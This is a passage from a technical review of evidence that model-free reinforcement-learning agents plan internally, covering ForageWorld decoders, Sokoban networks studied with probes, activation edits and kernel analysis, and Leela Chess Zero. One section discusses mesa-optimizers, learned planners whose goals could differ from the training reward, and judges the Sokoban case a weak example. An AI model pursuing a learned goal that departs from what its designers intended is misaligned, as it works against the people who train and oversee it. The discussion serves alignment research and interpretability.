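Simmons-Edler and colleagues used PPO to train model-free agents with a recurrent layer of 512 units for 3 billion steps. In some experiments, including those on decoding, they also trained the network to output the agent's current position relative to its starting point. The discount factor was 0.99, so the discount horizon was 100 steps. A skilled agent ate about once every 95 steps, so the next meal was usually within or close to that horizon, much like the rewards scattered over a grid in the second section.

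Discounting also makes a forager stay longer in a patch that is running out. At γ = 0.99, food 50 steps away is worth 61% as much as food available now, so even an ideal forager with that discount factor will leave later than one that doesn't discount. *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents* (2022) found that recurrent agents in a 3D foraging task came close to the best possible behaviour once the researchers took discounting into account.

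In a new arena, ForageWorld agents first walked in widening loops around their starting point, in a different direction each time. Later they went fairly directly between patches they had already found. They received no reward for exploring. Agents without a recurrent layer got stuck in small loops and died much sooner, so the behaviour depends on memory.

To find out how agents chose a patch, Simmons-Edler and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 7,978 choices by five agents. The strongest influences were how recently the agent had visited a patch and how many cows it had seen there, and agents tended to avoid patches where they had met predators. This suggests they remembered what they had found and used it. The preference for recently visited patches is harder to interpret, because those patches are probably also the nearest and the model did not include distance. The researchers also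 set the moment of choice at 50 steps before the agent ate, so the analysis can't show when the agent decided.

### Where the forager will be in fifty steps

The main evidence for planning comes from linear decoders. For each time difference Δt, the researchers fitted a matrix A and an offset b so that A·h_t + b, where h_t is the current hidden state, approximated the agent's position Δt steps earlier or later as closely as possible. They trained each decoder on the first three-quarters of every episode and tested it on the rest. The decoders beat the baseline up to 50 to 100 steps into the past and future.

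The baseline was the average distance the agent covers in the same time, which is roughly the error of guessing that it will stay where it is. A decoder can beat this guess without any information about a plan. The agent starts in the middle of the arena, so if it is now 40 squares to the east, it is only 8 squares from the eastern edge. If it moves 20 squares in the next 50 steps, they can't all be eastward, so guessing a position somewhat nearer the centre will be more accurate on average than guessing no movement. A stricter baseline would use the agent's actual position and recent movements to make the prediction, which would show whether the hidden state adds anything.

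Some evidence suggests that the decoders used more than the agent's current position. As the time difference grew, the decoders for past and future positions relied on more separate sets of units. If both had used only the current position, they should have relied on the same units. But the agent's direction of travel could also produce this separation, since it points away from where the agent has been and towards where it is going.

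The decoders also depended on the extra training in tracking position. Without it, they predicted past and future positions no better than chance. Yet agents that lacked this training moved around in much the same way and performed worse only in large arenas. Either they planned in a form that a linear decoder can't read, or they didn't need the decodable information to forage. This weakens the claim that training for reward alone produced the planning that the decoders seemed to reveal.

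In an article with the same title as the paper, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) make stronger claims. They call the decoding result a strong indicator of planning and say that agents planned their visits to patches up to hundreds of steps ahead. Neither analysis in the paper reaches that far into the future. The agents kept track of patches for hundreds or thousands of steps, but that is memory of the past. They also acknowledge that an agent walking towards food could be following a planned route, deciding from moment to moment from memory, or using a simple rule.

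The researchers trained agents without memory, without the position task, with a smaller network, with 90% of the weights removed and with a narrower field of view. These experiments show what an agent needs to learn the task. None of them altered a trained agent's hidden state to see whether the agent would go somewhere else, so the planning claim has not been tested causally.

### Telling a plan from a forecast

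An agent can be perfectly predictable without planning, as the corridor example showed. If its world is also predictable, the agent will always leave traces that a decoder can use to forecast what comes next.

Researchers can reduce this problem by studying situations in which the same circumstances lead to different futures. Suppose that a hero is midway between two equally attractive towers, and that in such cases it attacks the upper one half the time. A decoder that receives everything the hero has observed and done so far would be right about 50% of the time. If a decoder of the hidden state were right 90% of the time, the hidden state would have to contain something that the history doesn't determine, such as a choice the network has already made. (The network picks its actions partly at random, but those random picks are part of the history, so a complete enough decoder of the history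 could in principle recover the choice as well.)

Because of that last complication, even a large advantage over the baseline can't replace an intervention. The hidden state is calculated from the history, and a practical baseline may fail only because it is worse than the agent's network at extracting the relevant facts. Editing the hidden state while leaving the game unchanged separates the hidden state's effect from that of the history. If the hero then heads for the lower tower, the representation of the choice helped to cause the action.

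As with the maze agent, predicting a destination does not reveal a plan for reaching it. The OpenAI Five decoders predicted which building a hero would attack, but not the steps that would lead there. The ForageWorld decoders come closer, because predictions for 10, 20 and 50 steps ahead could together trace a route. Researchers could then try to change the route while keeping its end the same. Such edits are much easier to check in a small puzzle with fixed rules, and in Sokoban researchers have used them to confirm that a model-free network acts on its plans.

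## Sokoban: evidence that an agent without a world model forms plans

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a warehouse until each one is on a target. The player can't pull a box or push two at once, so some mistakes are permanent. A box pushed into a corner can't be moved again, and a box at the entrance to a corridor can block everything behind it. An agent that goes for the nearest reward can make a level unsolvable with its first push.

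The game is also much easier to study than Dota 2 because the agent sees the whole board, nothing happens by chance, and researchers can design levels by hand. In the standard version, the playable area is 8 × 8 squares with four boxes and four targets, and the agent has about 120 moves. It gets a reward of 1 for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for finishing the level. It loses 1 for pushing a box off a target and a small amount for every step.

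### Nine layers of computation per move

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza et al., 2019) examines whether a network can learn to plan without planning being built into its design. The network, called Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), has no search procedure and no component that predicts the next board.

The network's core has three stacked recurrent layers. Each layer's memory is a grid that matches the board, with 32 numbers, called channels, for every square. When a layer updates a square, it uses the numbers at that square and its eight neighbours, along with a summary of the whole board. Before each move, the network runs through all three layers three times. The top layer's output from each run, or tick, feeds into the bottom layer at the next tick. The network thus performs nine layers of computation in sequence before it moves, and its memory carries over to the next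 move. This version is called DRC(3,3).

After a billion training steps, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of new levels. A ResNet, an ordinary deep convolutional network without memory, solved 96%. I2A, which uses a learned world model to predict what will happen, solved 84%, though it had reached 90% in its original paper under different training conditions. Two networks whose structure imitates planning algorithms solved 57% and 56%. Evidently an agent can play Sokoban well without a built-in world model or planning algorithm.

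DRC(3,3) trained only on levels with four boxes, but its success rate fell by just 3.5% on levels with seven. The success rate of a smaller version, with one layer that ran once per move, fell by 18.5%.

### What the agent gains from standing still

The most suggestive behavioural evidence came from making the agent wait. Guez and colleagues replaced up to ten of a trained agent's moves at the start of a level with an action that did nothing, which gave the agent more time to compute but no new information. DRC agents then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels, which a weaker network had failed ten times. An agent whose memory was not laid out as a grid gained nothing. Taufeeque and colleagues, who trained their own DRC(3,3), found a gain of 4.7% from six of these "thinking steps", and a slight decline beyond 16.

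Thinking steps mostly prevent hasty pushes. Taufeeque and colleagues' agent solved some levels only when given six thinking steps. Without them, it put the first box on a target about four steps too early in these levels. In one level, it moved one box too soon, then blocked the path of a second while trying to deliver a third. With six thinking steps, it delivered the boxes in an order that kept the paths open.

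Guez and colleagues defined planning by its effects. They expected a planner to handle new situations, learn from relatively little data and make good use of extra thinking time, and their agent did all three. But a network could benefit from extra time without forming a plan. Its memory holds nothing about a new level, so it may need several ticks to work out simple facts, such as which squares would trap a box. These facts would improve its choice of next move even if it never evaluated later ones.

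Bush and colleagues designed levels that make this explanation less likely. A box and a target are at the far end of a corridor. Another target is in the corridor's entrance, with a second box beside it, and the agent starts next to that box. Pushing the second box onto the entrance target earns an immediate reward but seals the corridor. Without any thinking steps, their agent solved at least half of the levels with a corridor two squares long. To solve at least half, it needed two thinking steps when the corridor was 10 squares long and three when it was 14.

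The area around the first box looks much the same in all these levels, and only the distance to the other box changes. If the agent only needed time to recognise a dangerous square, it should need the same time for each corridor. The result suggests that the agent's first push depends on something up to 14 squares away, and that information from further away takes longer to affect it. As with the maze agent, though, a signal spreading from the far box could produce this result without the network representing a route.

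### A plan laid out on the board

To look for routes, Bush and colleagues trained their own DRC(3,3), which solved 97.3% of new levels, and tried to read two facts about each square from its memory:

- **Box push direction:** whether the agent will push a box off this square later in the level and, if so, which way the next one will go.
- **Agent approach direction:** whether the agent will step onto this square later and, if so, from which side it will next arrive.

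The possible answers are up, down, left, right and never. The correct answer depends on what the agent does later, so the researchers could label each board only after the level had ended. If a box is three squares to the left of a target and the agent will push it straight there, the label for box direction is "right" on the box's square and the two squares after it. Those three labels describe the box's whole route.

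The smallest probes received only the 32 numbers at one square of one layer of the network's memory. Bush and colleagues trained them on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 others. At every layer, these probes did far better than probes of the raw board. Adding the eight neighbouring squares improved the probes of the raw board a lot but hardly helped the probes of the memory. The network must therefore have gathered information from around the board and stored the result for each square at the matching place in its memory.

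Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network stores a list of moves in order. They trained larger probes, which took a layer's memory for the whole board as input, to predict the agent's action one to ten steps later. These probes were only slightly more accurate than probes given the raw board. The plan seems to be more like a map with arrows than a list of instructions. Where several planned paths meet, the map may not show which one the agent will take first. The plan still fits the definition used by Taufeeque and colleagues, because their test supplies the future board position along with the network's activations.

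Bush and colleagues gave the agent five thinking steps (15 ticks), during which it stood still, in each of 1,000 games and applied the probes after every tick. The map became more accurate over the 15 ticks, with the F1 score rising for both kinds of arrow. The board did not change, so the improvement must have come from the network's own computation. However, the score measures how well the map matched what the agent later did, not whether those actions were good.

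The researchers also tested 50 versions of the agent from early in its training. Versions with more readable arrows tended to gain more from thinking steps. This is weaker evidence, since many abilities improve together during training.

### Making the agent take the longer route

The maze experiments in an earlier section could not separate a destination from a route, because only one direct path led to each square. Bush and colleagues built two sets of levels that offered both a short route and a long one. In one set, the agent could take either route to walk to the boxes. In the other, it could push a box to its target along either route. Each set had 25 designs, which the researchers reflected and rotated to make 200 levels. The agent normally chose the short route.

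For each possible answer, a probe learns a list of 32 weights, w. To write an answer into the memory at a square, the researchers added these to the square's activations g:

g′ = g + w

They wrote "never" on squares along the short route and a single arrow at the start of the long one. The edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with random vectors of similar size. The table shows the success rate for edits to each layer, averaged over five probes or five sets of random vectors.

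| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, using the probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, using the probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random vectors worked surprisingly often, perhaps because disrupting the memory along the short route sometimes stops the agent from taking it. Their results also varied widely from one set to another, so the averages are imprecise. The difference was clearest for the box's route in layer 3, where the probe's vectors succeeded about 20 times as often as random ones.

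The researchers kept "never" on the short route at every step. Because the probe also learned to label walls "never", the edit might have made the short route look blocked. An agent that chose each move afresh would then take the long route too, even without a plan. But in the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the arrows in the memory soon traced the long route, although the researchers had written only the first of them. The network added the rest, as one would expect if the edit changed its plan.

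### Predictions 50 steps ahead

Taufeeque and colleagues criticised these hand-made levels as too simple to require much long-term planning. They trained a DRC(3,3) for two billion steps and tested their probes on the hardest standard levels, which a greedy player cannot solve. Their probes for box and agent directions resembled those of Bush and colleagues but read all three layers at once.

The box-direction probe correctly predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. For comparison, the median solution to an ordinary training level takes 30 steps. The 90% figure leaves out predicted moves that never happened. The F1 score of 86.4 in the next table includes them, but it covers predictions at all distances.

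The researchers then used the minimal edit from the first section to change what a probe predicted and checked whether the agent's behaviour changed to match.

| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Average causal effect | Best-case causal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box direction | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent direction | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to move | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to fill | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

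The average for box direction comes from about 24,000 edits, three alternative directions in each of about 8,000 situations. The agent tended not to follow an edit that would leave a box stuck, for example against a wall that the box would later need to leave. The researchers therefore also calculated a best case, which counts a situation as a success if any of the three directions worked without trapping the box.

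The best case is a lenient measure because an edit needs to succeed only once in three tries. If the three results were independent and each had a 49.3% chance of success, at least one would succeed in 1 − 0.507³ = 87% of situations, so the rise to 82.5% is not in itself evidence that the agent was avoiding traps. The average better shows how reliably a particular edit works. A success rate of about half is still a substantial effect, since the agent has to stand on a different side of a box to push it in a new direction.

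The gap between prediction and cause is clearest for the agent's own direction. The probe predicted it fairly well, but changing the prediction rarely changed the agent's movement. This seems to conflict with the success rates above 90% that Bush and colleagues achieved by editing the agent's path. The levels may explain the difference. In Bush and colleagues' levels, the agent was choosing how to walk to the boxes, so the edited paths didn't conflict with a plan for pushing them. Taufeeque and colleagues also controlled the agent's path in a simple level where two routes were equally good. They concluded that box directions take priority over agent directions. The agent must get behind a box to push it, so the planned push largely determines where it has to walk.

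The 50-step figure is how far ahead the probe can predict. In their causal tests, Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the square where the box, agent or target currently was, so those results are mainly about the next push. When they steered a box for four steps in a nearly empty level and then stopped, the agent worked out a shorter route and abandoned the one they had imposed. Together with the experiments by Bush and colleagues on whole routes, these results are strong evidence that the agent represents a plan and that the plan affects its actions. But neither study shows that changing a planned push 50 steps away would change the agent's present move.

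This still refutes the claim that an agent trained without a model cannot plan. Bush and colleagues suggest that the grid in the network's memory serves as an implicit model of the board. If so, the network learned a substitute for the model its algorithm lacks.

### Pacing to gain time

Taufeeque and colleagues' agent had no action for standing still. It sometimes walked in a small circle without touching a box. The researchers proposed that training had encouraged this habit, even though each step lost the agent 0.1 points, because circling gives the network time to improve its plan before the agent makes a push it can't undo.

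The agent made 13,702 such cycles on the medium-difficulty levels, most of which began in the first five steps. On hard levels, the plan was worse than usual when a cycle began. The box probe's F1 score was 51%, compared with 68% at the same point in games where the agent wasn't circling. The score then rose faster, by 0.96 percentage points per step instead of 0.60.

These figures alone could mean that an agent with a poor plan wanders about while its memory happens to improve. Three further experiments support the researchers' explanation:

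- Six thinking steps at the start of a level removed about 75% of the early cycles.
- The researchers replaced cycles with the same number of thinking steps. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then made the same moves as before for 30 steps or more.
- They retrained the agent with an action for standing still that cost less than moving. As waiting became cheaper, the agent waited more and walked in circles less, while the total number of steps it spent on the two stayed roughly constant.

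The last result shows that waiting can replace many of the agent's cycles. Not every cycle is useful, and some are probably accidents. The researchers also trained a probe to detect whether the agent was pacing, but it performed poorly, so there is no sign that the network represents pacing as such, even though an observer can explain what the cycles achieve.

### A plan longer than the discount horizon

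All three groups trained their agents on 20-step segments with γ = 0.97, which gives a discount horizon of about 33 steps. Guez and colleagues chose this low γ because it made training more stable, although it slightly reduced peak performance. The memory of Taufeeque and colleagues' agent predicted box moves at least 50 steps ahead, which is beyond both the discount horizon and the 20-step gradient window.

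Rewards beyond the discount horizon still affect which action is best, so there is no contradiction. At γ = 0.97, the weight on a reward 50 steps away is 0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22. The 10 points for finishing a level at that distance are worth about 2.2, more than the single point for pushing a box onto a target immediately. If that push would make the level unsolvable, the agent does better not to make it. Considering only these two rewards, the immediate point would be worth more only if the finish were more than about 75 steps away.

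The length of the plan probably depends more on the puzzle than on γ, as with the 40-step maze route in the second section. Most ordinary levels take fewer than fifty steps, so the fifty-step figure may partly reflect the length of the levels rather than a limit of the network. None of the three studies measured how the length of the plan changes with γ, so they don't rule out an effect of discounting.

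### Other networks and another game

The network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied has 1.29 million parameters, compared with OpenAI Five's 159 million. Its design also suits Sokoban unusually well, because both the game's rules and the network's updates depend on neighbouring squares. The network's memory has a place for each square, so the researchers knew where to look for a plan. The memory of an agent that controls a robot's joints or reads text isn't laid out this way.

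Other networks trained on Sokoban gave similar but often weaker results. Bush and colleagues tested a DRC with one layer run nine times per move. It solved 84.9% of new levels and gained only 0.8% on medium levels from five thinking steps. Edits to the agent's path worked very well, but edits to a box's route were less effective. A version with nine layers run once per move gained 5.3%, but it represented the two kinds of arrow robustly in only a few layers, and edits had to be four times as strong. Taufeeque and colleagues found that a single layer run once per move was noticeably worse at predicting distant pushes, and its box probe had an F1 score of 72.3.

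The ResNet that Taufeeque and colleagues trained keeps no memory from one move to the next, yet a probe predicted its box moves 50 steps ahead with 80% accuracy. The probe's predictions improved from layer to layer within a single pass, but not from one move to the next. Bush and colleagues changed the routes of another ResNet by editing its first layer, again with stronger edits. These preliminary results suggest that non-recurrent networks can also learn to plan.

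The evidence outside Sokoban is much weaker. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC on Mini PacMan, a maze game with moving ghosts, and found little sign of the agent-direction map that had worked in Sokoban. After this first idea failed, they did some experimentation and found that they could predict which squares the agent would visit in the next 16 steps, but they report no edits that changed the agent's route. They say that whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment is still an open question.

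The probes and edits also don't show how the network produces its arrows, or whether it compares alternative plans before choosing one. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) addresses the first question by tracing the plan to individual channels in the network that Taufeeque and colleagues trained.

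## Sokoban: how the network builds and corrects a plan

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, a 2026 conference paper by Taufeeque and three co-authors, explains much of how the DRC(3,3) network from their 2024 study produces its plan. The researchers examined each part of the network's memory and then the weights that connect the parts, rather than training classifiers on the activations.

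### A channel for each direction

The network's memory has 96 channels, 32 in each of its three layers, and the researchers inspected every one by hand. In 20 of them, a strong activation on a square meant that the agent would later push a box off that square in one particular direction. Ten others predicted the agent's own steps in the same way, and 29 combined several directions. The researchers call these 59 channels the path channels.

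Suppose a box has to go two squares down and then two to the right. The "down" channels are active on the first two squares of its route and the "right" channels on the next two, so an observer can read the route without a probe. The observer does need to know each channel's offset and sign, because many channels are shifted by a square or two relative to the board and some mark a planned push with a negative number.

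Of the other 37 channels, eight mainly mark the positions of targets, boxes or the agent, and eight hold the agent's next move. The researchers could not work out what the remaining 21 do.

Each direction has several channels, partly because they cover different periods. Short-term channels represent roughly the next 10 steps, and long-term channels represent steps 10 to 50. This separation matters when two boxes have to cross the same square. If the agent will push one box right from that square and later push another down from it, a short-term "right" channel stores the first push and a long-term "down" channel stores the second. After the first push, the second moves into a short-term channel. The network therefore stores some information about the order of pushes, which a single map of arrows could not show.

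To turn the plan into a move, the network copies each planned push into the agent's channels, shifted by one square because the agent has to stand behind the box. It also plans a path from the agent to the box. Another set of channels then picks out the step planned for the agent's current square and passes it to the output.

### Building a route from both ends

The network uses 3 × 3 grids of weights, called kernels, to update each square from its surroundings. Most of the planning algorithm consists of kernels that link one path channel to another.

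The network starts planning from the objects on the board. The weights that process the image activate path channels around boxes and the agent to mark where routes begin, and around targets to mark where routes end.

Other kernels then extend these segments. A box pushed right lands on the next square, where the agent could push it right again, so a forward kernel in the "right" channel copies activation one square to the right. A backward kernel copies it one square to the left, which lengthens a route that starts from the target. Turning kernels pass activation from one direction's channel to another's, for example from "down" to "right". They have smaller weights than the forward and backward kernels, so a segment usually continues straight until something blocks it.

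These kernels encode where a push would take a box, which is part of a world model.

A segment would continue through walls and past targets if nothing stopped it. The channels that mark fixed features of the board and the weights that process the image prevent this by adding negative values where a route has to stop.

The negative values also let the network abandon a bad route, a form of backtracking that needs no separate mechanism. A kernel that spreads positive activation along a route spreads negative activation in the same way. When a segment that grew backwards from a target hits a wall, the negative value at the wall travels back along the segment and erases it square by square. A weaker alternative at the last junction can then grow.

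Finally, on each square, the short-term channels for each direction reduce the activation of those for the other directions, so a small lead grows until one direction remains. The researchers call this a winner-takes-all mechanism. The long-term channels are not part of it, so the network can keep a later push in its plan without an earlier one suppressing it.

A 3 × 3 kernel can carry information only one square at a time, but the network applies many kernels before each move. On a 20 × 20 level, the segments extended 7 to 10 squares from the box and the target within the first four steps.

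### A board with two equal routes

A simplified version of a board from the paper shows how the parts work together. A box is in the top-left square of an open 3 × 3 area, and the target is in the bottom-right square. The agent has room to move around the area, so it can push the box down twice and then right twice, or right twice and then down twice.

Segments grow from the box in both directions and from the target back along both routes. The two routes share only their first and last squares, and they conflict only at the first, where one requires a push down and the other a push right. Call the activations of the two channels on that square d and r. With made-up weights, one update might be

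d ← 1.5d − 0.5r and r ← 1.4r − 0.5d

Each channel reinforces itself and inhibits the other, and "down" reinforces itself slightly more. If both start at 1, they develop as follows:

| Update | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.20 | 1.52 | 2.21 |
| Right | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.16 | −0.54 |

After five updates, "right" is negative on the box's square and only the downward route can start there. The real network also limits how large the values can get, but it behaved similarly. On the researchers' board, both routes were visible by the second tick of the first step, with nearly equal activations on the box's square. Neither route was better, but "down" had won by the end of the second step because of a bias in the weights.

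On a board of this kind, both routes stayed active when the researchers removed the kernels that connect the "down" and "right" channels. This is good evidence that competition between the channels determines the route.

### How well the evidence supports this account

To test whether the path channels store the plan, the researchers erased what a group of channels had kept from earlier steps. The network could still recompute those channels from the latest observation and the rest of its memory. Erasing the 59 path channels cut the solve rate on medium-difficulty levels by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. To compare groups of equal size, the researchers also erased 37 randomly chosen path channels, which cut the rate by 41.3%. The network therefore carries its plan from one step to the next mostly in the path channels. The other channels may still be important,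 because some of them, such as those for the next move, don't need to store anything for later steps.

The researchers also edited channels to change the agent's behavior in 10,000 recorded situations. The table compares the results with those from the 2024 probes.

| What the researchers edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Next move, spread across the board | 99.7% |
| Next move, on the agent's square | 98.9% |
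| Box and agent path channels together | 88.1% |
| Box path channels | 86.3% |
| Agent path channels | 53.2% |
| Box directions, using the 2024 probe | 82.5% |
| Agent directions, using the 2024 probe | 20.7% |

The two highest figures are weak evidence of planning, since those channels come just before the output. The others use the same lenient standard as the best-case figures in the previous section. The researchers argue that probes do worse because they also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. The results for the agent's path strongly support this, but for boxes the gain over the probe is within the margins of error.

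The evidence for backtracking is more specific. On one 20 × 20 level, a plan segment growing backward from the target took a wrong turn, hit a wall and faded, after which the correct route appeared. When the researchers forced the activations near that wall to be positive, the network kept the bad segment and planned a route through the wall. They repeated the edit in situations, drawn from 512 levels, where part of a plan had faded next to a negative value. The edit stopped the fading in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure to other uses of negative values in the short-term channels, such as the competition between directions, but did not separate those cases to check.

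Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, had a similar structure. The researchers labelled their channels automatically and found short-term and long-term path channels and extension kernels in all four, along with signs of the winner-takes-all pattern. The labelling method was imperfect, with an F1 score of 73.7% against the hand-made labels for box and agent channels on the original network. The comparison covers only the networks' structure, so the erasing and editing results still come from a single network.

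The account is also incomplete. The neat extension kernels are averages, and most individual kernels are shifted or messier. The researchers cannot explain how the agent decides when to leave one box and work on another, which is a large part of Sokoban's difficulty. Moving the agent one square sometimes changes the plan for no apparent reason.

In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave teams of six language-model agents a trained Sokoban network and asked, as Bush and colleagues had, whether such a network forms plans and how the plans guide its behaviour. The agents worked without internet access in an environment called Station. Over three runs, they recovered an average of 8.33 of the original paper's 11 findings. They did best at finding readable plans and less well at changing behaviour by editing them, and they did not discover that the network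 plans from both ends.

The experiment adds little to the evidence about the mechanism and is more informative about the agents' research ability. Nobody asked the agents about path channels or kernels, and their failure to find planning from both ends is not evidence against it. The language models date from 2026, so they may have seen the 2025 paper in training. Chung was also one of that paper's authors.

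### Whether this is search

Bush and colleagues had already seen the network build several routes at once, forward from boxes and backward from targets, and replace routes that turned out to be blocked. They concluded that its method strongly resembles a parallel form of bidirectional search, in which a program searches from both the start and the goal until the two searches meet. They described this part of their work as qualitative because it relies on inspecting examples of decoded plans.

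Taufeeque and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion in 2024, though with low confidence. Their definition of search requires a network to choose among several plans by their value, so they trained a probe to find each plan's value, but the probe failed. They also found no correlation between the number of thinking steps the network needed on a level and the number of positions examined by A*, a standard search algorithm. They acknowledged that the network might be searching by a different rule.

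In 2024, the researchers found no sign of several plans existing at the same time. Their later work shows that several plans do coexist on the board with two routes, and how the network selects one.

How the network evaluates paths remains the difficult part to explain. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* proposes that path activations work partly like the Q-values that DQN learns. Targets add positive activation, obstacles add negative activation, and both spread along the route. The network then selects the direction with the strongest activation.

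Unlike Q-values, the activations do not record how much reward a route would earn. Each step reduces the reward, so a shorter route should have a higher value. To test this, the researchers set up a level with routes of 13 and 7 squares and wrote all but two squares of each route into the network's memory. The network completed both routes and chose the longer one, which had the stronger activation. When the researchers left out three squares from the longer route and two from the shorter, the network chose the shorter one. It seems to choose whichever route connects first or most strongly. It normally finds short routes because they take fewer updates to complete.

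This could explain why the 2024 probe failed. If the network compares directions square by square, it may not contain a number that represents the value of a whole plan. The network still does not search under a strict reading of the 2024 definition, because it does not score complete outcomes. But the definition allows partial plans and rough rules for judging them, and the network generates competing routes, rejects those that hit obstacles and keeps one. On that looser reading, Bush and colleagues were right. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether checking that a route is possible counts as evaluating it.

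The analysis is clearest for a single box moving to a single target. A thorough search of Sokoban would compare different orders for moving the boxes, and nobody has yet shown how this network arrives at one.

### The claim to have found a mesa-optimizer

Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term mesa-optimizer in 2019. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* describes a mesa-optimizer as an AI that learns to pursue goals through internal reasoning. Training is one optimiser, because it adjusts a network to earn more reward. If the trained network also works out how to achieve a goal, it is a second optimiser, and its goal may differ from the reward. Such an agent could plan competently for the wrong goal, as the CoinRun agent might have done if it had planned its way to the end of the level.

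The researchers claim that their network settles whether mesa-optimizers that act in an environment exist. As evidence, they cite its planning algorithm and its path activations, which they interpret as a learned value function. These activations differ from the training reward because they leave out the penalty for each step, a difference the researchers call benign.

There is strong evidence that the network plans internally, but weaker evidence that it has a goal of its own. Activation spreads from the target squares because the image-processing weights start it there, and no experiment shows a goal that the network represents separately from its method of finding routes. How such a goal would differ from the reward also depends on which part of the network one treats as the value function. The network has an ordinary value output, trained to predict reward, which the researchers think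 probably estimates a plan's length by counting active squares in the path channels. If so, the network as a whole takes route length into account, even though the path activations do not select routes by length.

The network therefore fits the broad description of a mesa-optimizer, if one accepts spreading activation as reasoning and reaching targets as a goal. It is a much weaker example of the worrying case, in which a network plans towards something its designers did not want. In ordinary levels, the network's bias towards quick connections leads it to short routes, which the reward also favours. The researchers had to write partial routes into its memory to make this bias conflict with the reward.

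### Larger boards

An algorithm built from local kernels should work on a board of any size. However, the complete network cannot run on a larger board, because its final layers accept only the 10 × 10 image used in training (an 8 × 8 playing area and its walls). Taufeeque and colleagues replaced those layers with a small classifier that predicts the next move from the network's memory. The classifier agreed with the original layers 77.9% of the time on medium-difficulty levels. They then tested the modified network on a public collection of levels without further training.

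| Size of level | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 × 10 | 221 of 486 | 45% |
| One side longer than 10 | 38 of 203 | 19% |
| Both sides longer than 10 | 64 of 484 | 13% |

The network solved less than half of the levels that were no larger than its training levels, so size is not the only reason for its failures. These levels also come from a different source than the training levels, and the replacement classifier makes mistakes. But the largest levels the network solved had three to four times the area and number of boxes of those it trained on. An agent with memorised reactions to 10 × 10 boards could not do this, so the network does transfer what it learned to larger levels, though far from reliably.

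The network fails on simple levels when they are too long. The researchers built square levels in which a corridor zigzags from one side to the other. The network solved them up to 15 × 15 but failed at 16 × 16 and above, however many thinking steps it had. A person who can solve the smaller level would find the larger one tedious but no harder.

The later analysis of the kernels explains why. Activation weakens as a segment grows, and on a 40 × 40 level the plan faded after 10 to 15 squares. Training on small boards had made the kernels only as strong as those boards required. When the researchers multiplied the weights that update and maintain the memory by 1.2, the same network solved zigzag levels up to 25 × 25. It also solved a 40 × 40 version of the level used to study backtracking. The unmodified network could solve that level at 20 × 20 but not at 30 × 30.

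*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* gives two different values for the factor that solved the 40 × 40 level. The main text gives 1.4, but the detailed account in the appendix gives 1.2 and shows that the plan got stuck in a loop at 1.4. The appendix is probably right, because it reports what happened at both values.

A simplified calculation with invented percentages shows why the factor has to be chosen carefully. If each extension keeps 80% of the activation, about 4% is left after 15 squares (0.8¹⁵ ≈ 0.04). Multiplying by 1.2 raises the 80% to 96%, which leaves about 54%. Multiplying by 1.4 raises it to 112%, so the activation grows more than fivefold over the same distance, and a wrong route could become too strong to erase. The calculation matches what the researchers observed, including that even the network with the 1.2 factor failed on much larger levels because its plan faded.

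The critics' claim that agents look only a short way ahead is therefore correct for this network on long corridors, where its plans reach about 15 squares from either end. The immediate cause is the strength of the kernels. Because the researchers understood how the network built its plans, they could lengthen them without retraining it or changing the discount factor. They report the repair only for these two kinds of level, so it is unclear how many of the 420 large levels the network failed in 2024 because its plans faded, and how many because of the harder problem of moving several boxes in the right order.

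## Leela Chess Zero: looking ahead within a single pass

Researchers trained the Sokoban networks to study planning, whereas Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is a chess engine built to win games. It is the strongest engine based on a neural network. Leela normally chooses a move by tree search, in which it tries out many continuations and uses its network to guide which ones it explores and to estimate how good they are.

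Leela's search looks ahead by design. To find out whether the network has learned to look ahead by itself, researchers switch the search off. The network then chooses a move in a single pass through its 15 layers, which take in the board and output a probability for every legal move. A slightly smaller Leela network playing this way has reached ratings above 2600 on the chess website Lichess, below the best human players but far above most amateurs.

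### A network trained to imitate search

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes how Leela's networks learn. The engine plays games against itself and searches before each move. The policy output learns to match the share of search visits each move received. If 800 of 1,000 visits went to a knight move, the target for that move is 80%. The value output learns to predict the result of the game. Its target is the same at move 5 as at move 50, so no discount horizon applies.

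The whole process is reinforcement learning, because the engine improves by playing and its value estimates come from wins and losses. But the policy output learns by copying a search, whereas with PPO it would learn from how its own moves turn out. The network that researchers have studied most closely learned entirely from searches by an earlier Leela network, so its own training was supervised learning on data produced by reinforcement learning.

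The search also uses the exact rules of chess to work out where each move leads. Unlike the Sokoban networks, Leela therefore can't show whether an agent trained without a model can plan. But it can be used to test whether a network does in one pass some of the lookahead that the search did for it in training, or has only learned what kinds of move the search tends to favour.

### Puzzles that a weaker network fails

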